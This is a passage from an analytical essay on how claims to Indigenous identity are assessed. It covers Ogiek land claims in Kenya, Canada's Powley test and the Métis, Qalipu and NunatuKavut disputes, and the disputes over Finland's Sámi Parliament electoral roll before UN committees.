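The Standard's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* (2026) reports that Kenya's government has since drafted rules for the fund and will accept comments until 15 December 2026, but has not yet paid the money. According to Radio Generation's *Treasury seeks public views on Sh157.85m Ogiek community fund* (2026), people may comment in the Ogiek language, and the Treasury has published a translation of the rules. The Standard's *Ogiek have little to celebrate as evictions, broken court promises persist* (2026) reports that Ogiek leaders were still protesting about evictions from the Maasai Mau in August 2026.

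Another Ogiek community, on Mount Elgon, did better in a national court. In September 2022, a judge in Bungoma declared that 80,000 acres at Chepkitale were community land belonging to them, according to The Standard's *Ogiek craft 50-year strategic plan to reclaim their identity, heritage*. Families walked back to the land, some of them carrying beehives.

### Kuper's critique and the replies

Adam Kuper, who told the story of the ejected Boers, objects to the whole category. In *The Return of the Native* (2003) he argued that people now said "indigenous" where they used to say "primitive", with much the same picture in mind. He thought the movement assumed that descendants of a country's first inhabitants have a better right to its resources than later arrivals. Claimants then have to prove descent, and Kuper compared rights based on descent to the ideas of far-right parties in Europe.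 He also accused the movement of essentialism, the belief that each people has a fixed inner nature, in this case an ancient culture close to the land. He did not deny that many of these groups had suffered injustice, but he thought bad anthropology was a dangerous basis for correcting it.

Neither Parkipuny's speech nor the African Commission's concept relies on first arrival, so the charge about descent does not fit them. It fits the 2017 judgment somewhat better, because the court considered who had occupied the land first, but the remedy was title to land that a community had occupied and lost. Families all over Kenya inherit land by descent, and few people would call that far-right politics.

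Kuper's charge of essentialism is harder to dismiss. Donors wanted Maasai who fit their image of Indigenous people, and a court that asks about a traditional way of life gives claimants a reason to stress their oldest customs. Claridge writes that community members told her in 2013, while she was preparing evidence for a case about a forest, that "Ogiek" means "caretaker of all plants and wild animals". The translation may be accurate, but it also suited the case. She also reports that the guards who evicted the Ogiek in 2023 seized their livestock, so these hunter-gatherers evidently kept animals too. Such incentives can distort how a people describes itself, but the evictions and the neighbours' recognition of the Ogiek do not depend on that description.

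Justin Kenrick and Jerome Lewis, anthropologists who have worked with hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, replied to Kuper in *Indigenous peoples' rights and the politics of the term "indigenous"* (2004). They understood the term to describe a relationship in which more powerful neighbours or states take a people's land and treat its members as inferior. On this view, people who call themselves Indigenous are asking for an end to discrimination, not for privileges of birth.

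The relational account explains the Maasai claim better than Kuper's does, but a test based on mistreatment alone would include too many groups. The 2009 eviction notice covered other settlers in the Mau as well as the Ogiek. Many of these settlers were presumably poor and had nowhere to go, and they may deserve compensation too. The Ogiek differ from them in having a much longer history in the forest and a separate social life there, so the relational account still needs some test of continuity.

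Alan Barnard, who studies the Bushmen of the Kalahari, conceded more to Kuper. *Kalahari revisionism, Vienna and the "indigenous peoples" debate* (2006) accepts much of the criticism of "indigenous peoples" as an anthropological concept but defends it as a useful legal and political one. This is the most convincing of the replies. Law often draws lines that science does not, such as setting adulthood at eighteen. But the usefulness of a category does not show that a particular group belongs in it. If "Indigenous" is partly a tool of persuasion, courts have more reason to ask for evidence that a group qualifies.

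### Identity as a position taken under pressure

Indonesia's government under President Suharto, like many African governments, held that the country had no indigenous people or that everyone was equally indigenous. In *Articulating Indigenous Identity in Indonesia* (2000), the anthropologist Tania Li compared two places on the island of Sulawesi to explain why some groups claim to be Indigenous and others do not. People around Lake Lindu faced a plan for a hydroelectric dam. With support from activists, they presented their customs and ties to the land in terms that outsiders would recognise as Indigenous. Farmers in the Lauje hills fitted the usual image of a tribal people at least as well, but they had no comparable conflict or allies and made no such claim.

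Li concluded that a group's identification as Indigenous is "not natural or inevitable, but neither is it simply invented, adopted, or imposed". People take up this position in a struggle, using practices and memories they already have. She called this "articulation", a term borrowed from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, because the word means both expressing something and joining two things together. By expressing an identity, the people at Lindu also joined their cause to a wider movement.

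Parkipuny did the same when he connected the Maasai's losses to those of the Navajo. The activists who later spoke of "pastoralist livelihoods" took up a new position, though their cattle and grievances had not changed. If Li is right, strategy is a normal part of making true claims, and a group's silence does not show that it has no claim. The Lauje farmers might have met every objective criterion without ever calling themselves Indigenous, so a system that waits for groups to come forward will wrongly exclude some that have no allies.

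But Li's theory explains how claims arise, not which ones are true. The Volksfront also took up a position under pressure and drew on a real language and history. To tell such cases apart, a judge needs evidence other than what the claimant produced to support the claim. Parkipuny's 1975 thesis is evidence of this kind. For the Ogiek, the best example is Kenya's admission at the hearing that they were an Indigenous population, because Kenya had strong reason to deny it.

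## Métis and other contested claims in Canada

Parkipuny's thesis is good evidence because of its date. In *R. v. Powley* (2003), a case about moose hunting, the Supreme Court of Canada also made the timing of a claim part of a legal test.

Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982, protects the existing rights of the country's "aboriginal peoples", including the Indian, Inuit and Métis peoples. The Métis descend from unions between Europeans, often fur traders, and First Nations or Inuit women. The Supreme Court of Canada reserved the term in section 35 for peoples who developed their own customs, way of life and recognisable identity, separate from both sets of ancestors, so mixed ancestry alone does not make someone Métis in this sense.

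### The Powley test

On 22 October 1993, Steve Powley and his son Roddy shot a bull moose near Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, without a licence. Steve attached a handwritten tag to its ear giving the date, time and place of the kill, a note that the meat was for the winter, and his membership number in a Métis association. Ontario, which recognised no Métis right to hunt, charged both men. They admitted the facts but argued that the constitution protected them, and every court that heard the case agreed.

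The Supreme Court considered the community before the two men, because it regards Aboriginal rights as belonging to communities. It asked first whether a distinct Métis community had existed around Sault Ste. Marie before Europeans took effective control of the area, which it dated to just before 1850. Trading-post journals and a government surveyor's report of 1846 showed that one had. The court then asked whether the community still existed. The trial judge had called it largely an "invisible entity" from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1970s, but the Supreme Court accepted that it "went underground" and continued. Census records placed Métis families in the region through the 1890s, and a historian testified that many had been reluctant to call themselves Métis after the government crushed two Métis-led rebellions in the west. The court also found that hunting for food had been integral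 to the community's life before 1850 and had never stopped.

The court then set out three conditions for a person who claims a Métis right:

- Self-identification: the person identifies as a member of a Métis community.
- Ancestral connection: the person's ancestors belonged to the historic community "by birth, adoption, or other means". The court set no minimum share of Indigenous ancestry.
- Community acceptance: the present community accepts the person. The court looked mainly for past and continuing participation in a shared culture, which other members can confirm. A membership card from a Métis political organisation may help but is not enough.

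Martínez Cobo's test for individuals required only self-identification and acceptance by the community. Under the Powley test, the Osk could still adopt an outsider, but he could not exercise the right unless he also had an ancestral connection. The court added this condition so that the benefits of section 35 would reach people with a real link to the historic community. It also prevents a community from gaining rights-holders by recruiting people without that link.

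Dana's Lakeshore Nation has no historic community, so it would fail before anyone reached the three conditions. The requirement of a historic community is the most useful part of the judgment for assessing groups. The court said that it was not defining who is Métis and described its conditions for individuals as components of a future definition. It also left open whether the Métis of Sault Ste. Marie are a people of their own or part of a larger people around the Upper Great Lakes. The Inughuit lost on a similar question in Denmark.

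### Claims made late

The court added that self-identification, the first condition, should not be "of recent vintage", and that "claims that are made belatedly in order to benefit from a s. 35 right" do not satisfy it.

The timing of a claim is evidence of its motive because a reward can only influence people who know about it. Someone who called himself Métis in 1950, when the word brought mostly contempt, cannot have been seeking a hunting right that the constitution did not yet protect. But if someone first calls himself Métis a week after a game warden charges him, the charge is the likely reason.

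How strongly a late claim suggests falsehood depends on how many genuine claimants are also late. Suppose every false claimant waits for the reward, and half of the genuine ones do too. A late claim then doubles the odds of falsehood, which is stronger evidence than a motive alone but far from conclusive. In a town where families hid their identity for a century, nearly all the genuine claimants might be late as well, so the date would be almost useless as evidence. Early claims are more informative than late ones. A family letter from 1950 is good evidence that a claim is genuine, but a genuine claimant may lack one because the family didn't write letters.

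Under the court's rule, a claim that is both late and made to obtain the right fails outright, which goes further than treating lateness as evidence. This could exclude a man with undisputed Métis ancestry and the whole community's acceptance if he had never thought of himself as Métis until he was in trouble. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the history of Sault Ste. Marie, because if a community can go underground for a hundred years, some of its members will have said nothing about being Métis during that time. The court did say that a person's self-identification need not be constant, and the two holdings are compatible if people who kept quiet in public can show that they identified as Métis at home. But the evidence for that will come largely from their own families.

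### New Métis in Quebec and Nova Scotia

Canada's census counts people as Métis if they say they are, and requires no proof. In Quebec, the number of people counted as Métis rose from about 28,000 in 2006 to 69,000 in 2016, then fell to about 61,000 in 2021, the latest census with published figures on Indigenous identity. In Nova Scotia, it tripled from about 7,700 to 23,300 between 2006 and 2016, then fell to about 21,000 in 2021.

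Births cannot explain a population that more than doubles in ten years, so most of the increase must come from people who changed their census answer. But the increase does not measure the number of false claims. Most people who tick a box on a census form ask for nothing in return, and some respondents may have used *métis* only in its everyday French sense of a person of mixed ancestry.

Some of the organisations, however, went to court for hunting rights or asked governments to consult them. The sociologist Darryl Leroux studied these organisations in his 2019 book *Distorted Descent*, along with the genealogy forums where many of their members had found their ancestors. He found that people of French descent often based their claim to be Indigenous on one or a few seventeenth-century Indigenous women. Some traced their ancestry to women whom the records identify as French but later descendants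 had recast as Indigenous. Others relied on relatives who were not their direct ancestors.

A family tree has 2,048 places for ancestors eleven generations back, though the same person often fills several. The Powley test sets no minimum share of Indigenous ancestry, so the small fraction would not matter. But a woman who had children in New France in the 1650s may now have a very large number of descendants, most of whom have only ever considered themselves French Canadian. If a claimant's neighbours also descend from her, that ancestry does not distinguish a Métis community from the village around it. She may also have died before any Métis community existed in the area, in which case descent from her does not connect the claimant to one.

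Leroux also traced one of the largest Quebec organisations, the Métis community of Domaine-du-Roy and Seigneurie de Mingan, to local opposition to a treaty that the Innu, a First Nation in Quebec and Labrador, were negotiating over the same territory. On his account, some of the people who had fought Innu rights as non-Indigenous residents later claimed Indigenous rights themselves. This evidence, like Parkipuny's thesis, dates from before the claim, but here it suggests a strategic motive.

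The organisation and others like it replied that their communities are old and that families had hidden their Indigenous ancestry out of shame or fear. They also objected to Leroux's emphasis on genealogy, because they regard Métis identity as a culture handed down in families. Several scholars have defended the existence of Métis communities in the east. Michel Bouchard, Sébastien Malette and Guillaume Marcotte collected nineteenth-century references to *Bois-Brûlés*, an old name for the Métis, in the Outaouais region of western Quebec.

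The argument that a community concealed its identity deserves consideration, because the Supreme Court accepted it from Sault Ste. Marie. In that case, however, the court had post journals and a surveyor's report from before the concealment began. In a case over a hunting camp on public land, Quebec's courts found no comparable historic community in the Domaine-du-Roy area, a conclusion the province's Court of Appeal upheld in 2018. Leroux's genealogies would not have been enough to reach that conclusion, since a real community could contain many people with remote or mistaken family trees. The defeat in Domaine-du-Roy also does not settle the claim from the Outaouais, which has different records and needs its own examination.

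### The Qalipu enrolment

The Mi'kmaq, a First Nation of Canada's Atlantic coast, have a much less disputed presence on the island of Newfoundland. The terms under which Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949 made no provision for recognising them, according to *Qalipu Mi'kmaq First Nation agreement amendments*, a note by the law firm Gowling WLG. In 2008, after decades of litigation and negotiation, the federal government and the Federation of Newfoundland Indians agreed to create a band without reserve land, the Qalipu Mi'kmaq First Nation. Its founding members would gain Indian status, and with it access to federal programmes and services.

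An applicant had to have Canadian Indian ancestry and either belong to a Mi'kmaq community that existed before 1949 or descend from someone who did. The applicant also had to identify as a member of the Mi'kmaq group of Newfoundland and be accepted by it, both as of 22 September 2011, the day the band was formed. The government and the federation appointed equal numbers of members to the committee that decided applications, so the scheme combined outside verification with group acceptance.

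About 26,000 people applied to join Qalipu First Nation in the first year of enrolment, and another 4,000 applied before the band was created. By its own count, the band had 23,877 registered founding members at its creation. According to the federal government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the enrolment, more than 70,000 applications arrived in the last 14 months, about 46,000 of them between September and November 2012, just before the deadline. The total passed 101,000, and about two-thirds of the applicants did not live in any of the Mi'kmaq communities that the agreement was meant to recognise.

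The government said that it was neither reasonable nor credible to expect so many members. The surge in applications suggests that benefits attracted people, because the band's creation made those benefits available. It is weaker evidence of any one applicant's motives. People apply late for almost anything with a deadline, and those who saw a cousin receive a status card learned that they might qualify too.

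In 2013 the two parties signed a supplemental agreement that changed how the committee would assess claims. It asked for more documents, especially from people who lived elsewhere, and applied to everyone whose application had not already failed, including members who already had their cards. The government maintained that the criteria themselves had not changed. Indigenous Services Canada's *Qalipu Mi'kmaq First Nation enrolment process update* gives the results as of 2018:

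| Outcome | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the founding members list | 13,479 |
| Joined the list | 5,096 |
| Removed from the list | 10,396 |
| Refused | 71,711 |
| Total | 100,682 |

The revised list had 18,575 founding members, about 18 per cent of those who applied. About 2,700 of the people removed stayed in the band under another category of registration.

The number of people removed reflects badly on the enrolment. The first assessment admitted nearly 24,000 people, and the second removed more than four in ten of them. If the criteria were the same, either the first assessment wrongly admitted thousands of people or the second wrongly removed thousands. If the documents required in 2013 amounted to new criteria, the government changed the rules after people had relied on them.

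Some exclusions had nothing to do with identity. Gowling WLG's *Federal Court declares rejection of Qalipu First Nation applications unfair* describes two applicants the committee refused, one because he had signed only one of two boxes on the form and the other because he had allegedly not sent a long-form birth certificate.

Like the Supreme Court in *Powley*, the 2013 rules guarded against late claims. To prove self-identification, an applicant needed evidence from before the 2008 agreement. According to Qalipu First Nation's *Wells/Wells Court Ruling and Next Steps*, more than 50,000 people failed on self-identification. In May 2018 the Federal Court held that the parties could amend their agreement, but that this requirement was unreasonable and the people it excluded should have had a right to appeal. The ruling is easy to reconcile with *Powley*, because someone may have considered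 himself Mi'kmaq all his life without leaving a dated record of it, particularly on an island where no government had asked.

The reassessment that followed provides a rare measure of how many people such a rule wrongly excludes. Of those newly eligible for reassessment, 7,199 applied. The committee found that 582 of them met the condition of self-identification, and that 296, about 4 per cent of those who applied, met the remaining conditions as well. If the same share of all 50,000 had qualified, the rule would have excluded about 2,000 genuine members, but the true number is probably lower because people with good evidence were more likely to apply. The rule therefore led to some serious mistakes, but in the committee's judgement most of the people it excluded would have failed anyway.

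A later exception is harder to defend as a test of membership. It allowed applicants who had failed on group acceptance to succeed if they had served in the Canadian Armed Forces or the Royal Canadian Mounted Police by September 2011, because Mi'kmaw culture gives protectors a place of honour. A people may decide whom to honour with membership, but under this exception a soldier could get in while his brother, a schoolteacher with the same ancestors and the same ties to the same village, could not.

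The litigation has continued with a class action in which rejected applicants argue that the supplemental agreement was unlawful and seek damages and reconsideration. In another case, according to CBC News' *Decision in Qalipu First Nation membership court challenge 'a long time coming'*, a judge found that the federation had broken its own bylaws by entering into that agreement, and had thereby oppressed the five members who sued. Because the federation bypassed its members, the agreement is weaker evidence of whom the group accepts.

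### NunatuKavut

In Labrador, a whole group's identity is disputed. The NunatuKavut Community Council claims to speak for some 6,000 people in the south and centre of the region, whom it regards as Inuit. The recognised Inuit organisations reject its claim, and so does the Innu Nation, which represents the Innu of Labrador.

The Federal Court (2024) set out the group's history. By the council's own account, it began in 1981 as the Labrador Métis Association, became the Labrador Métis Nation in 1998 and took its present name in 2010. The association submitted its first land claim in 1991 as an "Inuit descendants claim", nineteen years before it dropped the word Métis. This weakens the case of its opponents, who often treat the change from Métis to Inuit as a sign of opportunism. The association was also founded the year before the constitution protected Métis or Inuit rights, although those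 rights were already under negotiation.

Ottawa found the evidence in the 1991 claim and two later submissions insufficient. The province's Court of Appeal was more favourable in 2007, in a case about whether the government had to consult the group before building a highway across its members' hunting and fishing grounds. The judges relied on unrefuted evidence that the members descended from Inuit who lived in southern and central Labrador before Europeans came, and that the members still used the land in similar ways.

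The judges thought the communities could be the historic Inuit of the area, altered by centuries of contact, a new Métis people that formed before European control, or a culture that formed only afterwards and had no protection under section 35. The court did not have to choose, because a "credible but unproven" claim was enough for the right to be consulted. The group could reasonably say that it did not yet know which label was correct. As at the UN's Working Group, a low threshold was sensible because meeting it gave a group the right to be heard but did not give it land.

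In 2018 the federal government opened talks with the NunatuKavut council about its rights. The minister, Carolyn Bennett, signed a memorandum of understanding in September 2019. Eye on the Arctic's *Canada says evidence on NunatuKavut council didn’t meet legal tests for* (2026) reports that people in her department had raised concerns beforehand. The memorandum described the council as an Indigenous collective "capable of holding" section 35 rights, but only for the purpose of the discussions, and most of it was not legally binding.

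The Innu Nation, which has been negotiating a treaty since 1978 over land that the council also claims, asked the Federal Court to strike down the memorandum. In June 2024 the court refused, holding that the decision to sign was not a matter for judges (Singh, 2024, *Federal Court rejects Labrador Innu group's bid to quash MOU*). The court said explicitly that it was not deciding whether the council represented an Aboriginal people. The NunatuKavut Community Council (2024) announced an "unequivocal win". Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's *Federal Court finds NCC-Crown MOU is not a determination of Section 35* (2024) emphasised the judge's finding that the document gave the council no rights. Each description was accurate about a different part of the judgment, but the council's supporters could easily have mistaken the win for a ruling on whether they were an Aboriginal people.

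By the summer of 2026, the council was running its own fishery without federal authorisation. According to Smellie (2026), in *Federal government says self-identified Inuit group is fishing illegally in Labrador*, the council encouraged members to fish together if they feared enforcement, and the fisheries department called the fishing illegal.

In September 2026 Ottawa ended Indigenous rights talks with the NunatuKavut council, saying that the council's evidence did not satisfy the courts' tests for Indigenous rights and title. The council can still apply for federal programmes that do not depend on section 35 (Global News, *Ottawa will not recognize ‘southern Inuit’ as holding Indigenous rights*). It responded that the government had given in to pressure from other Indigenous groups (Smellie, 2026, *Canada ends Indigenous rights talks with unrecognized Inuit group in Labrador*). It then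 asked the Federal Court to quash the decision, arguing that officials had ignored historical and genealogical evidence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Denied Indigenous rights, NunatuKavut council fighting Canada in Federal Court*).

The Inuit organisations' main argument is about who has the authority to decide who is Inuit. "Inuit identity is not something that can be self-declared", said Johannes Lampe, president of the Nunatsiavut Government, which governs the Inuit of northern Labrador under a 2005 land-claims agreement. In his view, other Inuit affirm a person's identity on the basis of culture and history. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami called the council a "fraudulent collective" that diverts money from Inuit.

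As at the UN's Working Group, the challenge comes from peers, but these peers are better placed to judge the claim. Nobody disputes that the objectors are Inuit, and those in northern Labrador know the families to the south. They also compete with the council for funds and influence, and the Innu Nation competes with it for land. RCI's *Nunatsiavut, NTI welcome Ottawa’s decision to end NunatuKavut participation in rights forum* reports that the organisation for the Inuit of Nunavut, which has no territory in Labrador, also supports the decision. An interest in land is less likely to explain its view, but that view may rest on trust in Nunatsiavut rather than its own knowledge of the south coast.

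Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's preferred definition is less persuasive than its members' testimony. The organization wants governments to follow a federal policy that defines Inuit as the people enrolled in one of four land-claims agreements, including Nunatsiavut's. The rule is convenient for distributing money, but it is based on past recognition and cannot be used to test a new claim. In 2004, it would have excluded the Inuit of northern Labrador, whose agreement had not yet come into force.

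The council's best evidence is still the 2007 judgment, but the judges applied a low standard to uncontested evidence. A claim can be credible enough for consultation and still fail as proof of rights, so the government's decision does not contradict the court's. In their statement to the press, officials did not specify which part of the tests the council had failed, though they offered to explain their findings to the council privately. Publishing those findings would help everyone. If the council's members lack Inuit ancestors, the 2007 court was misled. If they have Inuit ancestors but no continuous community, "fraudulent" is the wrong word, because they may be honestly mistaken about whether their ancestry makes them an Indigenous people.

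### Verification in 2026

Universities and other institutions face the same problem on a smaller scale when they fill posts reserved for Indigenous people. For years many of them took applicants at their word, until several scandals over well-known academics ended the practice. In the federal programme that reserves government contracts for Indigenous businesses, Global News found that officials had failed to check properly whether the owners were Indigenous.

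On 20 October 2026 the University of Toronto announced a process for verifying Indigenous identity that requires genealogical evidence and membership of a rights-bearing nation, Global News reports. It does not apply retroactively, but current staff who identify as Indigenous will go through it when they seek something new, such as a promotion, an award or research funding.

Six days earlier, someone had filed a complaint with the Law Society of Ontario about a lawyer who teaches Indigenous law at the university, alleging that she has no evidence of being Indigenous. The allegation remains untested. The lawyer says she has no documentary proof but has a "cherished understanding" that her grandmother was Anishinaabe. She also says she has been open about holding no Indigenous rights and has taken no position reserved for people who do. The wider disagreement is over what a person may claim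 on the basis of a family story. Her counsel disputes that only proven blood ties to a rights-bearing community can make someone Indigenous. Kim TallBear, a scholar of such claims and a citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, thinks that a person who cannot verify the connection may speak as a friend or ally, but not as an Anishinaabe person.

TallBear's position suits a claim like Dana's, which the Osk council checked and rejected. It is harder on someone whose records a government destroyed or sealed. For much of the twentieth century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools meant to assimilate them, and child-welfare agencies placed many others with non-Indigenous families. A woman taken by an agency at age two may have no family tree and no nation that knows of her. Unless the university makes exceptions, she would fail both of its requirements because of that removal.

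The Native Women's Association of Canada's policy of August 2026 provides alternative routes for people cut off by adoption or residential schools. This is sound because the schools and agencies kept files, so these people can often document their removal even when they can't document their family. The routes can still fail people whose files have burned or whose adoption nobody recorded. They also give false claimants an explanation for having no evidence, so the association would have to ask for some sign that the removal happened.

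Requiring both genealogy and membership could also overrule a nation's own decision. Suppose a nation adopted a boy forty years ago and he has sat on its council for the last ten. He is a member, but he would fail a strict genealogical test because he has no ancestor from that nation. A university that accepted the council's letter confirming his membership would respect the nation's judgement and avoid archival work. It might want to look further only where members dispute the letter or where there is no agreement that the group is a nation.

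That last case has already arisen in Newfoundland and Labrador. In *Safety and Well-being of NunatuKavut Inuit must be prioritized* (2026), the NunatuKavut Community Council objected in February to a verification policy at Memorial University, the province's main university. The council said the policy would affect its students' access to opportunities reserved for Indigenous people. A student from the south coast cannot prove her claim with a membership card if the university doubts the organisation that issued it. Her claim then depends on a dispute about the group, which she cannot settle herself.

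Ontario's human rights commission recommends a more limited approach. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *U of T case puts Indigenous identity fraud on HR’s radar* (2026), it advises employers to confirm identity for posts reserved for Indigenous people, even when a candidate identifies as Indigenous and has lived experience as an Indigenous person. But it wants employers to tailor checks to the position instead of checking everyone, and to avoid further marginalising the people they check. Under this approach, a physicist who mentions an Anishinaabe grandmother would not have to prove anything when applying for an ordinary promotion, whereas the University of Toronto's process might require her to produce a family tree.

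## The electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament in Finland

The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and north-western Russia. About 10,000 of them live in Finland, where the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament has about 6,000 voters. In the Canadian disputes, people who claimed to be Métis or Mi'kmaq mostly wanted hunting rights, federal benefits or reserved posts, whereas admission to the Sámi roll gives a person a say in who governs the Sámi. Enough false inclusions could give outsiders control of the parliament.

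### What a vote brings

Finland's constitution gives the Sámi self-government over their language and culture in their homeland, the northernmost part of the country, although they are a minority even there. Their parliament sits in Inari and has 21 seats, according to Jusoor Post's *Finnish MPs agree more rights for indigenous Sami parliament*. The 1995 Act on the Sámi Parliament required the authorities to negotiate with it over far-reaching measures that affected the Sámi, such as the use of state land and applications for mining permits, but the parliament could not veto them.

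A few votes can decide a seat in the Sámi Parliament. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019), on a complaint by Klemetti Näkkäläjärvi and 24 others, mention a candidate who won in 2015 with 81 votes. The complainants said that non-Sámi residents of the north had campaigned to register non-Sámi voters. They also feared that people with an interest in mining, mass tourism or large infrastructure projects would fill the roll with voters who would accept such projects. Finland did not contradict them. Enough false claimants on the roll could agree to a mine on everyone's land, which would do more harm than someone taking game under a false claim to a hunting right.

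### Three ways onto the roll

Under section 3 of the 1995 Act, applicants had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet at least one of three objective criteria:

- Language: the applicant, a parent or a grandparent learned Sámi as a first language.
- "Lapp" descent: the applicant descends from someone whom a land, tax or population register lists as a mountain, forest or fishing Lapp, an old word for Sámi that many now find offensive.
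- A parent's right to vote: at least one parent was, or could have been, on the roll for the Sámi Parliament or the delegation that preceded it.

An invented applicant, Aila, shows how the language criterion works. Aila grew up in Helsinki and speaks only Finnish, but her grandmother spoke only Sámi until she started school. Aila qualifies because she also considers herself Sámi. Her brother has the same grandmother but does not qualify, because he considers himself only Finnish.

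Mikko, also invented, comes from a family that has spoken Finnish for as long as anyone remembers, but an eighteenth-century tax register lists one of his ancestors as a fishing Lapp. If he considers himself Sámi, he qualifies under the wording of the Act. In practice, he would not have qualified before 2011. Until then, according to Näkkäläjärvi's group, the Sámi Parliament and Finland's highest administrative court agreed that such an entry was not enough proof by itself.

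They had good reason to distrust the registers. The tax depended on where people lived and how they made their living, so non-Sámi who fished or herded reindeer in the area paid it too, while some Sámi did not. The registers also named only men. Näkkäläjärvi's group cited a mathematician's estimate that about 512,000 descendants of Lapp taxpayers are alive today, equal to roughly one in eleven people in Finland. Most would never apply, but the roll would double if little more than 1 per cent applied and were accepted.

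The Supreme Administrative Court's *ECLI:FI:KHO:2019:89* (2019) illustrates the parent criterion. The applicant, A, had a great-grandmother whose first language was Sámi. She was one generation too far back for A to use the language criterion, but A's mother could have registered as her granddaughter, so A qualified as the mother's child. A's children can then qualify through A, and their children through them, so a registered family's descendants can stay eligible long after its last native speaker has died.

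### The court's "overall consideration"

Applicants refused by the Sámi Parliament's Election Committee could appeal to the parliament's Executive Board and then to the Supreme Administrative Court. Other Sámi could not take part because the proceedings were confidential. Since only refused applicants could appeal, the court could correct mistaken exclusions but had no opportunity to remove people who had been admitted by mistake.

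On 26 September 2011 the court admitted four people whom the Sámi Parliament had refused. It reasoned that they should count as Sámi when the matter was assessed as a whole, an approach that became known as "overall consideration". One of the four had an ancestor listed in a land and tax register from 1825, so he met the Lapp criterion as the Act worded it. In his case the court arguably followed the text more closely than the Sámi Parliament had.

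Hundreds of people applied to join the electoral roll before the election of September and October 2015. The Supreme Administrative Court heard 182 appeals. On 30 September, four days before voting ended, it admitted 93 people and rejected 89. The blog *solidarity sharing and hope* (2015) counted about 200 applicants and described them as people of Sámi descent, whereas Näkkäläjärvi's group described those the court admitted as non-Sámi.

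Another group of Sámi took the matter to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. According to its *Opinion adopted by the Committee under article 14 of the Convention* (2022), they counted at least 53 admissions by overall consideration in which the court had not shown that the applicant met any objective criterion. Some of the other applicants got in because a relative had been admitted by overall consideration in 2011.

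In one woman's appeal, for example, the court agreed with the Sámi Parliament that she met none of the objective criteria, but found that she had shown a strong devotion to Sámi language and culture and admitted her to the electoral roll. The case is described in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019), which concerns a separate complaint by Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament.

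Sanila-Aikio also described a case in which the court admitted one sibling and refused the other, although they had the same family history. She said the only difference was how they had described their identification as Sámi. Siblings can fairly get different results, as Aila and her brother would, because the Act requires applicants to consider themselves Sámi. But the court was using the strength of that feeling to replace the missing objective criterion, and judging it partly from what applicants wrote about themselves. This gives an advantage to applicants who write well and to those who are dishonest.

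In a University of Lapland thesis, Labba found no support in the Act or its drafting papers for the court's method of overall consideration. The court's best defence is that it relied on UN advice in 2011. Two years earlier, the UN's racial discrimination committee had called Finland's approach "too restrictive" and asked Finland to give more weight to how individuals identified themselves. In 2012 the committee objected that the court had given too little weight to the Sámi's right to determine their own membership, but the court used the same method again in 2015.

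The committee had not warned Finland in 2009 that the two principles could conflict. Even so, the court could have followed the committee's advice without setting the Act aside. The Sámi who complained to the racial discrimination committee suggested that the court should have interpreted each of the three criteria generously while still requiring applicants to meet one. It might, for instance, have accepted a neighbour's memory as evidence that a grandmother's first language was Sámi.

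In November 2015 the Sámi Parliament's Executive Board ordered a new election without the 93 voters. The court quashed the order in January 2016, holding that the board could not reopen cases the court had decided. According to Sanila-Aikio, the Sámi Parliament had to pay 11,645 euros in legal costs to 27 people who had contested the order.

### The UN committees' decisions

Both complaints to the Human Rights Committee invoked four articles of the covenant on civil and political rights. Article 1 protects the self-determination of peoples, Article 25 the right to vote and take part in public affairs, Article 26 equality before the law, and Article 27 the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture and use their language together. The committee published its decisions on 1 February 2019. It could not hear individual complaints under Article 1, but it used that article to interpret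 Articles 25 and 27.

The committee began with the principle that conditions on voting must be objective and reasonable. Finland had chosen the Sámi Parliament as the way for the Sámi to take part in decisions about their culture, so their rights under Article 27 depended on the parliament's ability to represent them. The committee also cited the UN Declaration's articles on belonging to an Indigenous people and on a people's power to determine its membership. It concluded that diluting the vote of an Indigenous community can harm every member, even one who was not a party to the court cases.

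The committee then found that the court had departed from the agreed interpretation of section 3. In most cases the court had required no objective criterion, and had asked instead whether the applicant's opinion of being Sámi was "strong". This interfered with the Sámi's ability to determine who is Sámi, and the committee did not regard it as a reasonable and objective test. It found a violation of Article 25, alone and together with Article 27, and told Finland to review section 3. It did not examine equality before the law.

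The committee recognized limits on a people's power to exclude, repeating the rule from *Kitok v. Sweden*, an earlier case, that a restriction on a member of a minority must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the minority's survival and welfare. Sanila-Aikio herself accepted that courts could overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or discriminatory, but pointed out that the court had found neither fault in any of the 93 cases.

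There was little evidence of practical harm. Sanila-Aikio estimated that at least two members owed their seats to the new voters, but acknowledged that any estimate was speculative because the ballot was secret. She also thought that divisions in the new Sámi Parliament had left it unable to stop a law on state forests. But the government had removed the protections for the Sámi from that bill in 2015, before the new parliament first met. The committee was right not to rely on such effects, because voters have a legitimate complaint when ineligible people take part in their election, even if they can't prove that the result would have been different.

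A more serious weakness is that the committee heard only from Finland and from Sámi who opposed the rulings. It treated the agreed interpretation as correct partly because Finland did not contest it. None of the 93 was a party, so nobody argued that the older interpretation had also departed from the text, by refusing to accept Lapp descent as sufficient. That argument would not have justified admitting people who met no criterion, but it might have helped the man with the ancestor in the 1825 register.

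Anne Nuorgam and 22 others, some of them from Norway, Sweden and Russia, brought the complaint to the racial discrimination committee. The committee considered only those under Finland's jurisdiction. The complainants invoked the rights to equal treatment before courts, to political participation, and to economic, social and cultural life without racial discrimination. They argued that overall consideration had led to arbitrary results. They said that in Enontekiö the court had admitted every applicant named Vieltojärvi and refused those named Keskitalo, although the two families shared a genealogy.

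In April 2022 the committee found that Finland had violated the racial discrimination convention. In 2012 it had already asked Finland to respect the Sámi's right to determine their own members and to be free from forced assimilation. Nuorgam, a former chair of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told Euronews (2022) that some of the people the court had previously admitted had no strong connection to Sámi culture and that "we identified them as Finns".

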